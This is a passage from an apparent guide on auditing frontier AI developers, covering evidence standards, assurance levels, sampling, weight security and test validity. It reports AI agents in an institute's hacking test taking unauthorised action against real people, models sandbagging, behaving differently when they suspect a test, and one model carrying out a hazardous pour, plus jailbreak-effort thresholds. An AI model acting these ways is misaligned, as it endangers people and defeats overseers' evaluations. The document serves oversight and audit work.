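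The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, often before release, offers a partial check on this. In a statement on 12 October 2026, it set out the practices it thinks developers most urgently need. According to AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), progress has outpaced several of the practices companies use to manage risk, and risks now emerge earlier, during development. AISI draws on three years of testing and plans to work with developers on best practice that could later inform formal standards, but it does not seek to mandate requirements. An auditor can therefore cite the statement to show that a knowledgeable public body considers a practice necessary, but cannot report a developer that ignores the practice as breaking a rule.

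AISI is also not wholly independent of the companies. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities but note that it cannot compel anyone to share a model. Because AISI relies on developers' goodwill, it has some reason to avoid recommending measures they would refuse.

### Criteria for tests of dangerous abilities

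Governments have published fairly detailed guidance on test quality. *Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is written for outside evaluators, but an auditor can turn much of it into criteria for the developer's own tests.

| Guidance | Criterion an auditor could write | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Define precisely, in advance, what the test measures | Before each test, the developer recorded the ability it was measuring and what the test left out | Dated test plan |
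| Consider whether the model has already seen the questions | The developer kept the questions private and searched the training data for them | Access list; search results |
| Record each change made during testing, the reason and the effect | The developer logged every round of elicitation | Log with the score after each round |
| Check automatic grading against human judgement | Specialists regraded a representative sample of the answers | The sample, with both sets of grades |

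These criteria would have exposed the weak pathogen test used by the hypothetical developer with the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The log would have shown how little the staff had done to raise the model's score. The test plan might also have shown that the questions covered textbook facts, although the company was worried about the ability to carry out laboratory work.

The network also warns that automation can lead evaluators to favour tests that a machine can score easily. This matters for weapons tests, where an expert may need an hour to grade a laboratory plan, while a multiple-choice answer takes a second.

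The guidance covers only existing automated tests. It leaves out attacks on safeguards, tests of agents on long tasks, and studies of whether a model makes people more capable. The omitted tests are the most likely to settle whether a model could help someone cause a catastrophe.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes a study of the last kind. Novices attempt a simulation of the main steps in a biological attack, some with the model and some without, and the testers compare the groups' success rates. The auditor would still have to write the criteria for judging the study. At a minimum, both groups should have similar skills, the same time and the same internet access, and the group with the model should use a version that does not refuse to help. Otherwise nobody could tell whether a small difference between the groups came from a good safeguard or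 a badly run study.

For safeguards, AISI's *Principles for Evaluating Misuse Safeguards of Frontier AI Systems* proposes recommended practices, with a template that developers can fill in. The auditor can then check the completed template, though the developer writes the answers.

### RAND's security levels for model weights

The best-known criteria for protecting model weights come from RAND, an American research institute. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav et al., 2024) describes 38 ways to steal a model and defines five security levels. A system reaches a level if it would probably stop an attacker with the resources specified for that level.

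| Level | Attacker | Approximate resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional looking for an easy target | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | A criminal syndicate or an insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state agency on a standard operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

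Unlike ISO/IEC 27001, the scale specifies the attackers that a developer's security should withstand. A developer that claims the third level is claiming that its security would probably stop ten skilled professionals with a million dollars. The European Code's minimum security goal corresponds roughly to that level.

An auditor can set the threshold for evidence in two parts. The developer shows which control blocks each of the 38 routes, and a team of hired attackers then tries the most promising routes. The developer fails if the team gets the weights; otherwise, the result depends on how hard the team tried. Three testers working for three weeks have far less time than the attackers at the third level, so the auditor should report which routes the team tried and for how many hours, rather than announce that the system has reached that level. A private auditor could hardly imitate the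 attackers at the fourth and fifth levels, so much of the finding there would rest on expert judgement about the design.

The criterion should name every place that holds the weights. Brundage and colleagues warn that a company may protect its public service well but leave its training systems or internal storage exposed. They add that a developer may send custom weights to a data centre that a customer controls. They report that at least two frontier developers have had research secrets stolen.

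Testing the model is no substitute for checking the company's security. Filters and refusals do not protect against someone who steals the weights, as Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) note in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on security recommends combining ordinary measures, such as locked buildings and written procedures, with measures specific to frontier AI.

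RAND's scale does not determine which level a model needs, so the auditor can take the level from the developer's own claim or from the Code. If a developer claims the third level but excludes some insiders, the report should record a narrower claim, because that level includes insiders.

### Risks inside the company before release

Gomez and colleagues find that outside assurance mostly does not cover companies' internal use of frontier models before release. At that stage, a staff member could misuse a model, a thief could copy it, or the model could take harmful actions while working on its own.

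AISI had an accident of the last kind. In August 2026 it reported that agents in a test of hacking ability had taken sustained action against real people, beyond what their task allowed. AISI had given the agents internet access to imitate the tools of a real attacker. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and made three changes: tighter control of internet access, monitoring of tests while they run, and a review of how it designs tests and their surroundings. It resumed most of its testing around the end of September. Since a specialist government institute can lose control of a test, a developer that runs many more tests should expect an auditor to ask about them.

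American agencies published the most usable wording that October. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, sets out ten voluntary practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. CISA is responsible for protecting American infrastructure from cyberattacks. The agencies use "super intelligence" (SI) to mean highly capable AI.

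They define an SI control incident as one in which agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. AISI's August incident seems to fit, because nobody told the agents to act against real people. An auditor can ask the developer for every event that meets the definition, including any its staff filed as software bugs. "Significant" is somewhat open to interpretation, so the auditor should ask for borderline cases too.

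The auditor still has to rewrite these practices as criteria. One practice is to validate and secure monitors, the systems that watch what agents do. An auditor could write: "From January to June, the developer tested each monitor every month by having an agent attempt forbidden actions, and repaired any monitor that missed one before running more agents under it." Here the auditor has added the monthly schedule and the repair rule. The evidence would be the test records, the repair log and the results of a few tests that the auditor designs itself. Another practice is to verify and strengthen containment before agents resume work. The auditor can check this by comparing the date of the last repair with the date of the restart.

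OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides the company's controls along similar lines. During research, OpenAI contains models in isolated environments. Once staff start using a model, the company tests its alignment and monitors its behaviour closely. OpenAI's account is a reason to ask other developers about these controls, but it doesn't prove that the controls work.

An auditor could not realistically test every version of a model in development. Gomez and colleagues say such tests may be infeasible for models that change rapidly, while controls on access and monitoring change more slowly, and governance more slowly still. Criteria for this stage should therefore mostly cover who can use an unfinished model, what the model can access, and who can stop it.

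Judging whether an action was unintended also requires a record of what the developer intended. Several developers publish model specifications, which describe how a model should behave. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) offers guidance on writing them because little independent guidance existed. Auditors can use a clear specification as a criterion for unintended behaviour in general, both before and after release.

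### Rubrics and reporting templates

Researchers have written several scoring schemes for company documents. In *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung proposed grading frameworks from A to F on each of seven criteria, which have 21 indicators in total. They suggested using surveys, structured expert discussions or audits to produce the grades.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) draws 65 criteria from risk management in safety-critical industries and applies them to twelve company frameworks, which scored between 8 and 35 percent. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored only 52 percent. An auditor who relied on AI companies' current practice alone would therefore miss about half of what the criteria cover. The low scores could mean that AI companies are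 far behind safety-critical industries, or that some of the criteria do not suit AI.

In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) reviewed 25 papers, interviewed ten experts and produced a template for how evaluators report their work. Its three principles are that evaluators should justify their choices, state their assumptions and admit their limitations. They should also report six features: who they are, what they evaluated, how they did it, what access and resources they had, how the developer chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work.

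The researchers then scored 20 evaluation reports on frontier systems from 2023 to 2025. They gave each item 2 for a comprehensive account, 1 for a minimal one and 0 for none. The average was 0.86. Reports did best on limitations, at 1.30, and worst on the integrity of the process, at 0.15, because 17 of the 20 disclosed nothing about how the evaluators were chosen or paid. Access averaged 0.35, and no report described it comprehensively. Reporting assumptions was a central argument in 23 of the 25 papers, but only 12 of the 20 reports mentioned any. Scores varied even within one company, with the averages for four Google DeepMind documents ranging from 0.56 to 1.44.

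These scores measure disclosure, so a report could earn full marks for the item on outside review by stating that it had none and explaining why. An auditor should therefore use the template to decide what to ask about the developer's evidence, not to judge how good that evidence is. Many of the 20 reports came from developers testing their own models, and some questions about payment make little sense for those reports.

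For biological and chemical tests, McCaslin and colleagues wrote a more specialised reporting standard, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025). They consulted 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society, and produced a three-page template with examples of good answers. An auditor could require the developer to complete the template for each test and then check the answers against the original records.

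### How an expert criterion earns authority

Criteria from law are presumed suitable, but an auditor has to justify relying on an expert's criterion, and can start by checking who wrote it. Kembery and colleagues put fifteen names on their guidance, so a reader can look up their employers and earlier views, which isn't possible with an anonymous checklist.

Experts who write criteria should also state their evidence, rather than just say that experts agree. Staufer and colleagues show how each of the 25 papers bears on each item in their template, so a critic can dispute a particular item.

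A trial on old records will often expose bad wording before it affects a real verdict. Two auditors should apply the draft separately to the same material and compare their findings. The raw rate of agreement can mislead, because auditors who pass nearly everything will agree often by chance. Suppose two auditors judge whether the elicitation was adequate in 50 test reports. Each passes 40, and they agree on 38, or 76 percent. If each had simply handed out passes at random at the same rate, they would have agreed on 68 percent, the sum of 0.8 × 0.8 for shared passes and 0.2 × 0.2 for shared failures. A common measure called Cohen's kappa divides the improvement over chance by the greatest improvement possible:

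(0.76 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.25

A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so this criterion needs better wording. High agreement would show only that the auditors interpret the criterion the same way, not that the test behind it is valid.

Outside comment can expose an invalid test, provided the experts writing the criteria seek it from people likely to disagree with them. For a test of biological abilities, those might include laboratory scientists who doubt that chatbots help much. The experts should publish the main objections, including those they rejected, with their replies.

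#### The charge that experts lack legitimacy

These experts are unelected, and a small group of them does much of the writing. Anka Reuel and Stephen Casper co-wrote *Audit Cards*, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* and the January 2026 auditing proposal. Markus Anderljung co-wrote the last two and the grading rubric. When these documents agree, it is partly because the same people wrote them, so an auditor should not count the agreement as independent support.

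The circle also has its own concerns. Its most developed criteria cover weapons, cyberattacks and the loss of control over AI. It has nothing comparable to RAND's levels for social effects, the emptiest row in the table. Someone who works with children harmed by chatbots might reasonably say that the experts filled the gaps they cared about. An auditor who wants to fill the gap on social effects would need to bring in psychologists and doctors, and should state in the report that the audit does not cover these effects until they have produced testable criteria.

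Without expert-written criteria, an audit would still depend on expert judgement. The auditor would have to decide privately whether a test was good enough, and nobody could inspect that judgement in advance. Publishing the criteria at least lets opponents challenge them.

The objection is much stronger for some questions than others. Whether a quiz measures the ability to make a weapon is a technical question, so a biologist's answer deserves more weight than a legislator's. But AI experts have no special claim to decide how much risk the public should accept, because that isn't a technical question. The auditor can take the testing method from experts and the acceptable level of risk from the law, or at least from a public commitment by the developer.

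The experts will sometimes disagree on technical matters too. One group might accept written questions as a test of biological ability, while another insists on a laboratory study with novices. The auditor could then adopt both criteria and report both results, even if the model passes one and fails the other.

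## Deciding how much evidence is enough

A criterion sets out what the developer must do, but not how much evidence the auditor needs before accepting that the developer did it. Accountants split this problem into the sufficiency of evidence (its quantity) and its appropriateness (its quality, meaning relevance to the criterion and reliability). These definitions come from *AS 1105*, the audit evidence standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which supervises the auditors of companies listed in the United States. The international counterpart, ISA 500, has nearly the same definitions in the edition that New Zealand's External Reporting Board (XRB) published in February 2026, *International Standard on Auditing (New Zealand) 500, Audit Evidence*.

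Both standards are for audits of company accounts, so a frontier AI auditor borrows their reasoning rather than complying with them. In August, IAASB (2026) proposed revising ISA 500 with a new definition of audit evidence and stronger requirements for judging whether information is reliable. Comments close on 15 December, and IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) schedules the final text for the last quarter of 2027. An auditor who cites ISA 500 before then should name the edition.

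An auditor needs more evidence when the risk is higher and less when the evidence is better. But adding more poor evidence doesn't make up for its poor quality. Suppose a developer provides 5,000 transcripts in which its model refused plainly worded requests for help with a pathogen. Another 5,000 would add almost nothing, because a real attacker would disguise the request. The auditor would learn much more from fifty hours of attempts by a skilled attacker.

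Relevance depends partly on where the auditor starts looking. In the XRB's example, an auditor who suspects a company has left debts out of its books won't find them by checking the recorded debts, and should look at unpaid invoices and later payments instead. For the same reason, an auditor looking for skipped safety reviews starts from the release log rather than the committee's minutes.

### From a company's statement to a repeated test

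The PCAOB and the XRB give similar rules for ranking evidence by reliability. Original documents are more reliable than copies, written records are more reliable than recollections, and evidence the auditor obtains directly is more reliable than evidence it gets through someone else. The table applies these rules to the hypothetical developer whose model scored 22 out of 100 on a pathogen test, and lists the evidence roughly from weakest to strongest.

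| Kind of evidence | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | The head of safety says the model scored 22 | The auditor has only the speaker's word |
| Company document | A report gives the score and describes the method | The writer may have left out other runs |
| Original record | The auditor extracts the raw answers and the test log itself | Staff may have been able to alter the log |
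| Outside report | Evaluators whom the company hired confirm the score | Its value depends on their skill, access and freedom |
| Observation | The auditor watches staff run the test | Staff may take more care than usual |
| Repetition | The auditor runs the same test on the same model | Any flaw in the test's design remains |

The XRB warns that such rankings have important exceptions, since an independent source may know little about the subject. A developer's own specialists could easily produce better evidence than an outside firm that has never tested an agent. Repeating a test also doesn't correct its weaknesses, so an auditor who repeated the developer's weak test would get 22 again. The 71 came from a test that used the auditor's own elicitation.

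Interviews are more useful for finding problems than for ruling them out. The PCAOB does not accept inquiry alone as sufficient evidence that a control works. One engineer's account of a skipped review can lead the auditor to proof of a breach, but assurances from twenty colleagues that nobody skips reviews would not establish that the developer complied.

Before relying on any data the company produced, the auditor also has to check that it is accurate and complete. Evidence is stronger when different kinds agree, and the auditor has to investigate further when they don't. If minutes dated 9 June discuss a test that finished on 11 June according to the computer logs, the auditor can't just choose the more convenient record.

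### The four AI Assurance Levels

Financial auditors usually offer either "limited" or "reasonable" assurance. The four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that Brundage and colleagues propose describe how confident the auditor is in its conclusion, so an auditor could report with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. The estimates of readiness in the table date from January 2026.

| Level | Duration | Estimated cost | Estimated readiness | Example of a conclusion |
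|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Achievable already | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months, at least | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment | The auditor reproduced the company's ability tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure for this deployment |
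| AAL-3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 | The auditor sees all major training runs, and computing records rule out hidden runs above an agreed size |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 | Hardware checks and cryptographic logs confirm that the company kept agreed limits on fine-tuning, even allowing for attempts to cheat |

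At AAL-1, the auditor examines one system from the outside. It sends prompts to several versions of the model, reads their answers and written reasoning, and can switch the safety filters on and off. It also runs its own private tests, makes a limited attempt to break the safeguards, reads the documents the company provides and interviews a few key staff. This can reveal dangerous abilities that appear under standard tests, basic failures of safeguards, and glaring gaps between the company's policies and its documentation. It can't reveal abilities that require sophisticated elicitation, practices that differ from the documents, systems the company did not mention, or deliberate concealment. The auditor accepts most of the company's statements without verifying them, and some professions would not call the result an audit.

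At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on evidence it gathers itself. It gets partial access to the internals of key systems, samples of the training data and logs, records of the company's computing use, and unredacted safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It repeats a sample of the company's tests, removes every safeguard to see what the model can do, and checks for sandbagging, meaning deliberately poor performance on a test. It also interviews staff from several departments about how they really make decisions. An auditor at this level should catch carelessness, selective reporting of favourable results, and departures from policy in the areas it examines. It may miss problems outside those areas, secret training runs, and sophisticated fraud, because it assumes that its samples are representative and that the company is not actively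 deceiving it.

AAL-3 removes most of the need for that trust. The auditor has full access to every model, including its weights, and may examine any system, process or decision. It monitors deployments automatically, follows internal communications about safety, and reviews major decisions as managers make them. The company no longer pays the auditor directly. The auditor should detect most concealment, and any large undisclosed training run if the computing records are adequate. The remaining danger is that someone has compromised the monitoring, or tampered with the hardware before it arrived.

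AAL-4 is for readers who assume that a well-funded company will cheat if it can. Several audit teams that share no tools or suppliers make unannounced inspections, check logs that record any tampering, and destroy samples of hardware to look for alterations. They also offer rewards to whistleblowers. Brundage and colleagues envision uses such as verifying a US-China agreement on AI safety. A completely new method of evasion could still succeed, as could one that exploits an unknown flaw in a trusted cryptographic algorithm.

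"Frontier AI Auditing" recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for every frontier developer and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It describes its own cost figures as loose guesses. In January it called AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, and its dates for reaching both depended on large investments starting soon, so an auditor should not plan around those dates.

The scale combines how deeply an auditor looks with how much of the company the audit covers, so it is awkward to apply to an audit that spends six months on the protection of model weights and three weeks on everything else. An audit report would be more informative if it stated a level for each criterion and gave the overall conclusion a level no higher than the lowest among the criteria it depends on.

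### One criterion at each level

The developer's pathogen test illustrates how the evidence threshold rises. Suppose the criterion is that "from January to June, every model the developer released, or gave to more than 100 employees, stayed below 40 correct answers out of 100 when testers tried as hard as a realistic attacker would."

| Level | Evidence needed for a finding of "met" | How the finding could still be wrong |
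|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The auditor's own test of the main model, with filters off, after three weeks of elicitation; a signed list of the other models and their scores | Longer elicitation would have raised the score; the list is incomplete |
| AAL-2 | Months of elicitation on the main models with all safeguards removed; repeated tests of a random sample of the rest; a check that the tested models match the deployed ones | A model outside the sample scores above 40; the company has hidden one |
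| AAL-3 | Tests of every model, repeated after each material change; computing records that account for every large training run | Someone has falsified the monitoring |
| AAL-4 | Tests by separate teams; hardware checks and tamper-evident logs that confirm no other model exists | The company used a method of evasion that nobody knows about |

The limit is 40 at every assurance level, and only the required proof becomes more demanding. This follows from the IAASB's rule that a criterion's suitability doesn't depend on the level of assurance. An auditor at AAL-1 could honestly report that the developer met the criterion, and another at AAL-2 could later find a score of 71. The first auditor would have been wrong but not negligent, so readers need to see the assurance level next to the verdict.

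Reporting a failure takes much less evidence. If the model answers 71 questions correctly in the first week, the auditor can report "not met" at any level after ruling out a grading error.

### Sampling decisions and records

Some criteria cover too many events for the auditor to check each one. For example, a developer might make 1,200 release decisions in a year, counting minor updates and releases to staff, under a rule that requires a completed safety check before each. The auditor can check a random sample of these decisions. *Sampling Methodologies* (2020), from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, shows how large the sample needs to be.

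If 5 percent of the decisions broke the rule, each random pick would have a 95 percent chance of being clean. The chance that 59 picks would all be clean is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8 percent. So if the auditor checks 59 decisions and finds no departure, it can say with 95 percent confidence that the departure rate is below about 5 percent. More exactly, a rate of 5 percent or higher would produce such a clean sample less than one time in 20. The general formula, where C is the confidence level and p is the highest departure rate the auditor will tolerate, is:

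n = ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(1 − p)

For 95 percent confidence and a tolerance of 5 percent, the formula gives 58.4, so the auditor checks 59 decisions. A tolerance of 1 percent requires 299. The formula doesn't include the size of the population and suits populations of about 100 or more. If the developer made only four major releases, the auditor should check all four.

One departure changes the result considerably. McGraw Hill's *Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance*, which reproduces figures from the AICPA's sampling guide, gives an upper limit of 7.7 percent for one departure in 60 items. The limit is 5.2 percent for one in 90 and 4.7 percent for one in 100. To stay at 5 percent with one departure, the auditor needs a sample of about 93. At a true rate of 5 percent, the chance of finding no more than one departure in 93 is:

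0.95⁹³ + 93 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹² ≈ 0.05

If an auditor finds one departure in 59, then checks 34 more items and passes the developer because those are clean, the developer has had a second chance that the arithmetic above does not include. With a true departure rate of 5 percent, the developer would pass at one stage or the other about 7.5 percent of the time, rather than 5 percent. The auditor can plan for two stages, but must do so before drawing the sample and use larger numbers. The OCC likewise forbids its examiners to change the tolerance or the confidence level once they have selected the items.

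A tolerance of 5 percent may also be far too high. It would allow almost 60 unchecked releases among the 1,200, and one of them could be the developer's most dangerous model. The PCAOB lets auditors test every item, pick specific items or take a sample, and a combination works well here. The auditor could check all 12 releases of new models and a random sample of the 1,188 minor updates. It must report the two results separately, because results for items picked for their importance can't be reliably generalized to the rest. The developer could then fail the criterion for skipping a check on one new model, whatever the rate of skipped checks among minor updates.

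### Why the arithmetic breaks down for attacks on models

The same method seems to offer a simple test of safeguards. If 300 independent attempts to get help with a weapon all fail, the 95 percent upper bound on the success rate is about 1 percent. Dividing three by the number of attempts approximates this bound.

Even if this bound were valid, it would provide little assurance. At a success rate of 1 percent, a person who tried 100 times would have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. To lower the bound to one in a million, the auditor would need about three million attempts with no successes.

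The bound is usually not valid, because testers can't draw prompts at random from a list of all possible prompts. They write the prompts themselves, often by varying a few templates. If the 300 attempts were variations on ten ideas, and each idea either worked every time or never, they would provide only as much evidence as ten attempts. The upper bound would then be 26 percent, assuming the ten ideas were a random sample of everything an attacker might think of.

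Attackers also look for weak points instead of sampling evenly. *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis* (2013) uses an imaginary industrial device to show how random tests can miss a small dangerous region. The device has 2,500 possible states, and about one in 100 clearly exceeds the safety limit. Of 100 random samples of 90 states each, 45 contained no violation. With 59 draws, the chance of missing every state that clearly exceeds the limit is about 55 percent. This doesn't contradict the statistics, because 59 clean draws only support a claim about 95 percent of the states. But an attacker can search the other 5 percent for weeks and then share whatever works.

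For safeguards, the threshold should specify the effort behind the attack rather than a number of prompts. The auditor might require four specialists to work for a total of 200 hours, with a description of the filters, a chance to adapt after every failure and no help from the developer in choosing targets. If they fail, the auditor can report that people with those skills and that information did not bypass the safeguards in 200 hours, which is a narrower claim than a 1 percent bound but one the evidence supports.

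### Whether the test is valid

A larger sample doesn't correct a test that measures the wrong thing. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), a paper on models that recognise when they are being tested, separates several such problems. A test has construct validity if it measures the property it is meant to measure, ecological validity if its conditions resemble real use, and inference validity if its results support the claim drawn from them.

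A pathogen test made up of textbook questions may lack construct validity. A score is also hard to interpret without a comparison. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends validated baselines, such as human performance on the same questions. Even a score of 22 out of 100 would be alarming if trained microbiologists averaged 25. The network also tells evaluators to watch for tests that have become so easy that they no longer distinguish between strong models, and to prefer varied questions, since many similar ones may share the same flaw.

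Weak elicitation is especially misleading because the statistics can look excellent. For a score of 22 out of 100, a 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 14 to 30, below the limit of 40. Yet the auditor later obtained 71 from the same model. The interval accounts for chance in the choice of questions, but not for testers who made too little effort. Testers can also make the opposite error by tuning their prompts to one set of questions until the score no longer reflects a general ability. The auditor should therefore try its final method on questions that were not used to develop it.

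Ecological validity requires the tested system to match the one people use. Brundage and colleagues point out that two deployments of the same model can carry different risks because of their instructions, filters, tools, memory or limits on use. They call the gradual change in these settings configuration drift. A developer might test a model in May without internet access and give it a browser in June, and the May result would then be weak evidence about the June product. The auditor should record the whole configuration, compare it with the live system, and specify which changes would invalidate the finding. A company may also have riskier versions that it never offered for testing, such as a model with looser safeguards for one customer.

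#### Models that recognise a test

The PCAOB notes that staff may carry out a procedure differently when an auditor is watching. Models can also behave differently when they are being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* cites experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which suppressing a model's reasoning about its situation increased covert behaviour, while adding reasoning about being tested reduced it. Because the researchers changed the reasoning themselves, these results are better evidence of cause and effect than a correlation would be.

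*SayDo* (2026), a November benchmark of models that control robots, covers recent models but provides only correlations. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash behaved unsafely in 24 percent of the episodes in which it seemed to suspect a test, and in 39 percent of the others. Two other models with public weights differed in the same direction. Suspicion did not always lead to caution. In one episode, a model reasoned that it was probably in a simulated test, decided that the test "probably wants the pour done", and went ahead with a hazardous pour.

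The size of the error depends on how often a model suspects it is being tested. Suppose the whole gap for DeepSeek's model was due to suspicion, and the model suspected a test in a fifth of episodes. The measured rate of unsafe behaviour would then be 36 percent instead of 39, which would rarely change a verdict. If it suspected a test every time, the measured rate would be 24 percent, and the auditor would miss more than a third of the unsafe behaviour.

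A model may recognise a test without writing anything about it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that Deckenbach and colleagues (2026) found that knowledge about evaluations may make models safer even when their reasoning never mentions a test. The absence of such remarks is therefore weak evidence that a model did not recognise the test. The same paper reports that Knecht and colleagues (2026) added or removed explicit remarks about testing in models with public weights and saw at most small effects on their answers. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) found that the size and even the direction of the effect differ between models, so an auditor cannot apply a standard correction.

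A better approach is to measure how much the audited model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test. An auditor with access to the model's internal workings can suppress that recognition and run the test again. An auditor with less access can compare the test results with the model's behaviour on real tasks, using records from which the company has removed personal data. If the results differ a lot, the auditor should base the finding on the less favourable one or record "could not determine".

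### Evidence for safety, security and risk management

Safety criteria should require separate tests of a model's abilities and its safeguards. To find out what the model can do, the auditor needs a version that doesn't refuse requests. To test the safeguards, the auditor needs the product as customers receive it and testers who try hard to get past its defences. If the model clearly lacks a dangerous ability, the developer needs weaker proof of its safeguards against that danger. The auditor should also test the assembled product, because a model that refuses a harmful request in a single chat might still help a user who divides the task between several chats, or an agent that combines many innocent-looking steps.

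For security, attack exercises and access records make up for each other's weaknesses. An exercise can show that a route to the model weights is open, but not whether anyone has used it. Access records can show who used it if the system logged the event. The auditor can check the records by looking for traces of its own testers from the exercise. If the testers reached a protected server in March and the March log doesn't show them, a clean log for the other eleven months is weak evidence that nobody else reached it.

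Auditing risk management calls for tracing decisions from beginning to end. The auditor picks a release, finds the policy in force that day, and follows the test results, the committee's discussion and the approval. It then separately interviews the person who ran the tests and the person who approved the release, and asks each what test result would have stopped the release. Different answers would suggest that the company had no working limit, even if its minutes were in order. The auditor should also pick a few warnings that staff raised and trace how the company handled them, because starting only from approved releases may miss warnings that were ignored.

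Some promises concern events that haven't happened, such as a commitment to pause training if a model proves too dangerous, so no record can show that the company kept them. For stated intentions like these, the XRB suggests looking at whether management has carried out earlier ones, why it chose this course and whether it can follow it. An auditor could ask whether the company has ever delayed a release when the delay hurt its business, and whether the person who is supposed to order the pause has the technical means to do so. The auditor could use this evidence to conclude that the company is prepared to pause, but not to predict that it will.

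### When evidence is missing or refused

Financial auditors can depart from a clean opinion in three ways. A qualified opinion is favourable except for a stated matter. An adverse opinion means the accounts as a whole are wrong, and a disclaimer means the auditor gives no opinion. Under IAASB's *ISA 705 (Revised)*, the choice depends on whether the auditor found something wrong or could not get the evidence, and on how much of the accounts the problem affects. Under PCAOB's *AS 3105*, the auditor should ordinarily disclaim an opinion when the client imposes restrictions that significantly limit the audit.

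Applied to a criterion about the protection of model weights, these rules could work as follows.

| Situation | Finding | Conclusion on security |
|---|---|---|
| The company lost two weeks of logs in an outage, and the rest of the period is clean | Could not determine for those two weeks | Qualified |
| The company refuses access to one of the two data centres that hold the weights | Could not determine | Normally a disclaimer |
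| The auditor's testers copy the weights through one forgotten server, and all other routes hold | Not met | Qualified or adverse, depending on how much that server exposed |
| Any administrator can copy the weights unseen | Not met | Adverse |

The PCAOB says a qualification should refer to the possible effects of a gap in the evidence, not to the gap itself. An auditor would therefore write "except for any unauthorised transfers in the two weeks without logs" rather than "except for the limits on our access", so that readers don't have to work out what might have gone wrong.

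Missing company records are different from evidence that nobody could have yet. If the company had a log and deleted it under its retention policy, the PCAOB treats the loss as a limit on the audit, and the opinion has to reflect it. If the question concerns the future, conclusive evidence does not exist yet, so the auditor judges whether the evidence that is or should be available supports management's analysis. For example, nobody can prove today that a model will never contribute to a catastrophe. An auditor shouldn't disclaim every opinion on safety for that reason, but also shouldn't excuse a developer for skipping a feasible test.

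Brundage and colleagues go further and recommend that auditors draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification, which means treating the refusal as a sign that the evidence would have been unfavourable. They cite ISA 705 and AS 3105 as precedents, but those standards offer only partial support. Under AS 3105, the auditor responds to a refusal by issuing a qualified opinion or a disclaimer, not by finding that the accounts are wrong. The XRB's standard is closer to their recommendation because it counts management's refusal to provide a requested statement as audit evidence.

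The argument for adverse inferences is that a developer with bad results would otherwise do better by hiding them, because "could not determine" looks less damaging than "not met". But companies sometimes have honest reasons to withhold evidence. Privacy law may protect the data, and export controls may prevent a foreign member of the audit team from seeing a file. Most such problems can be solved in practice, for example by letting a smaller team read the material on the company's premises under a stricter confidentiality agreement.

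A fair rule would let the auditor draw an inference from a refusal only if the record exists, the developer controls it, and the developer has rejected a secure way of showing it without giving an adequate reason. The inference should also be closely related to the refused evidence. If a developer claims that its monitoring has never missed a serious incident but will not show the incident log, the auditor may reasonably infer that the log does not support the claim, but not that the model weights are unprotected. The report should label the conclusion as an inference, include the developer's explanation, and list it separately from findings based on evidence the auditor has seen.

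## Combining the sources into one set of criteria

The law, the standards, the developer's promises and the expert literature together give the auditor a long list of requirements. Many of them overlap, a few conflict, and most lack an evidence threshold. The auditor can turn the list into one set of criteria in seven steps:

1. List the claims in scope, such as "nobody can steal the weights of an unreleased model".
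2. For each claim, collect every requirement that bears on it, with its exact wording, section number and date.
3. Map the requirements against each other to find the overlaps.
4. Resolve the conflicts.
5. Fill the remaining gaps with expert-written criteria.
6. Attach an evidence threshold to each criterion.
7. Record where each part of each criterion came from, including anything the auditor added.

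The claims come first so that the sources don't determine the scope. An auditor who began with the state laws would probably never write a criterion on stolen user data, because the security clause in those laws covers only model weights. The record of origins is the last step, but the auditor has to start keeping it during the second step. That record lets a developer challenge something the auditor added to a law's requirements without disputing the law itself.

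### Mapping the requirements that overlap

Two requirements on the same subject may demand different things. The NIST report *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines*, by Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan, gives a method for recording how such requirements relate. According to Cyber Compliance Watch's summary of the method, *NIST IR 8477*, two requirements may be identical or equivalent, one may support the other, or they may be contrary.

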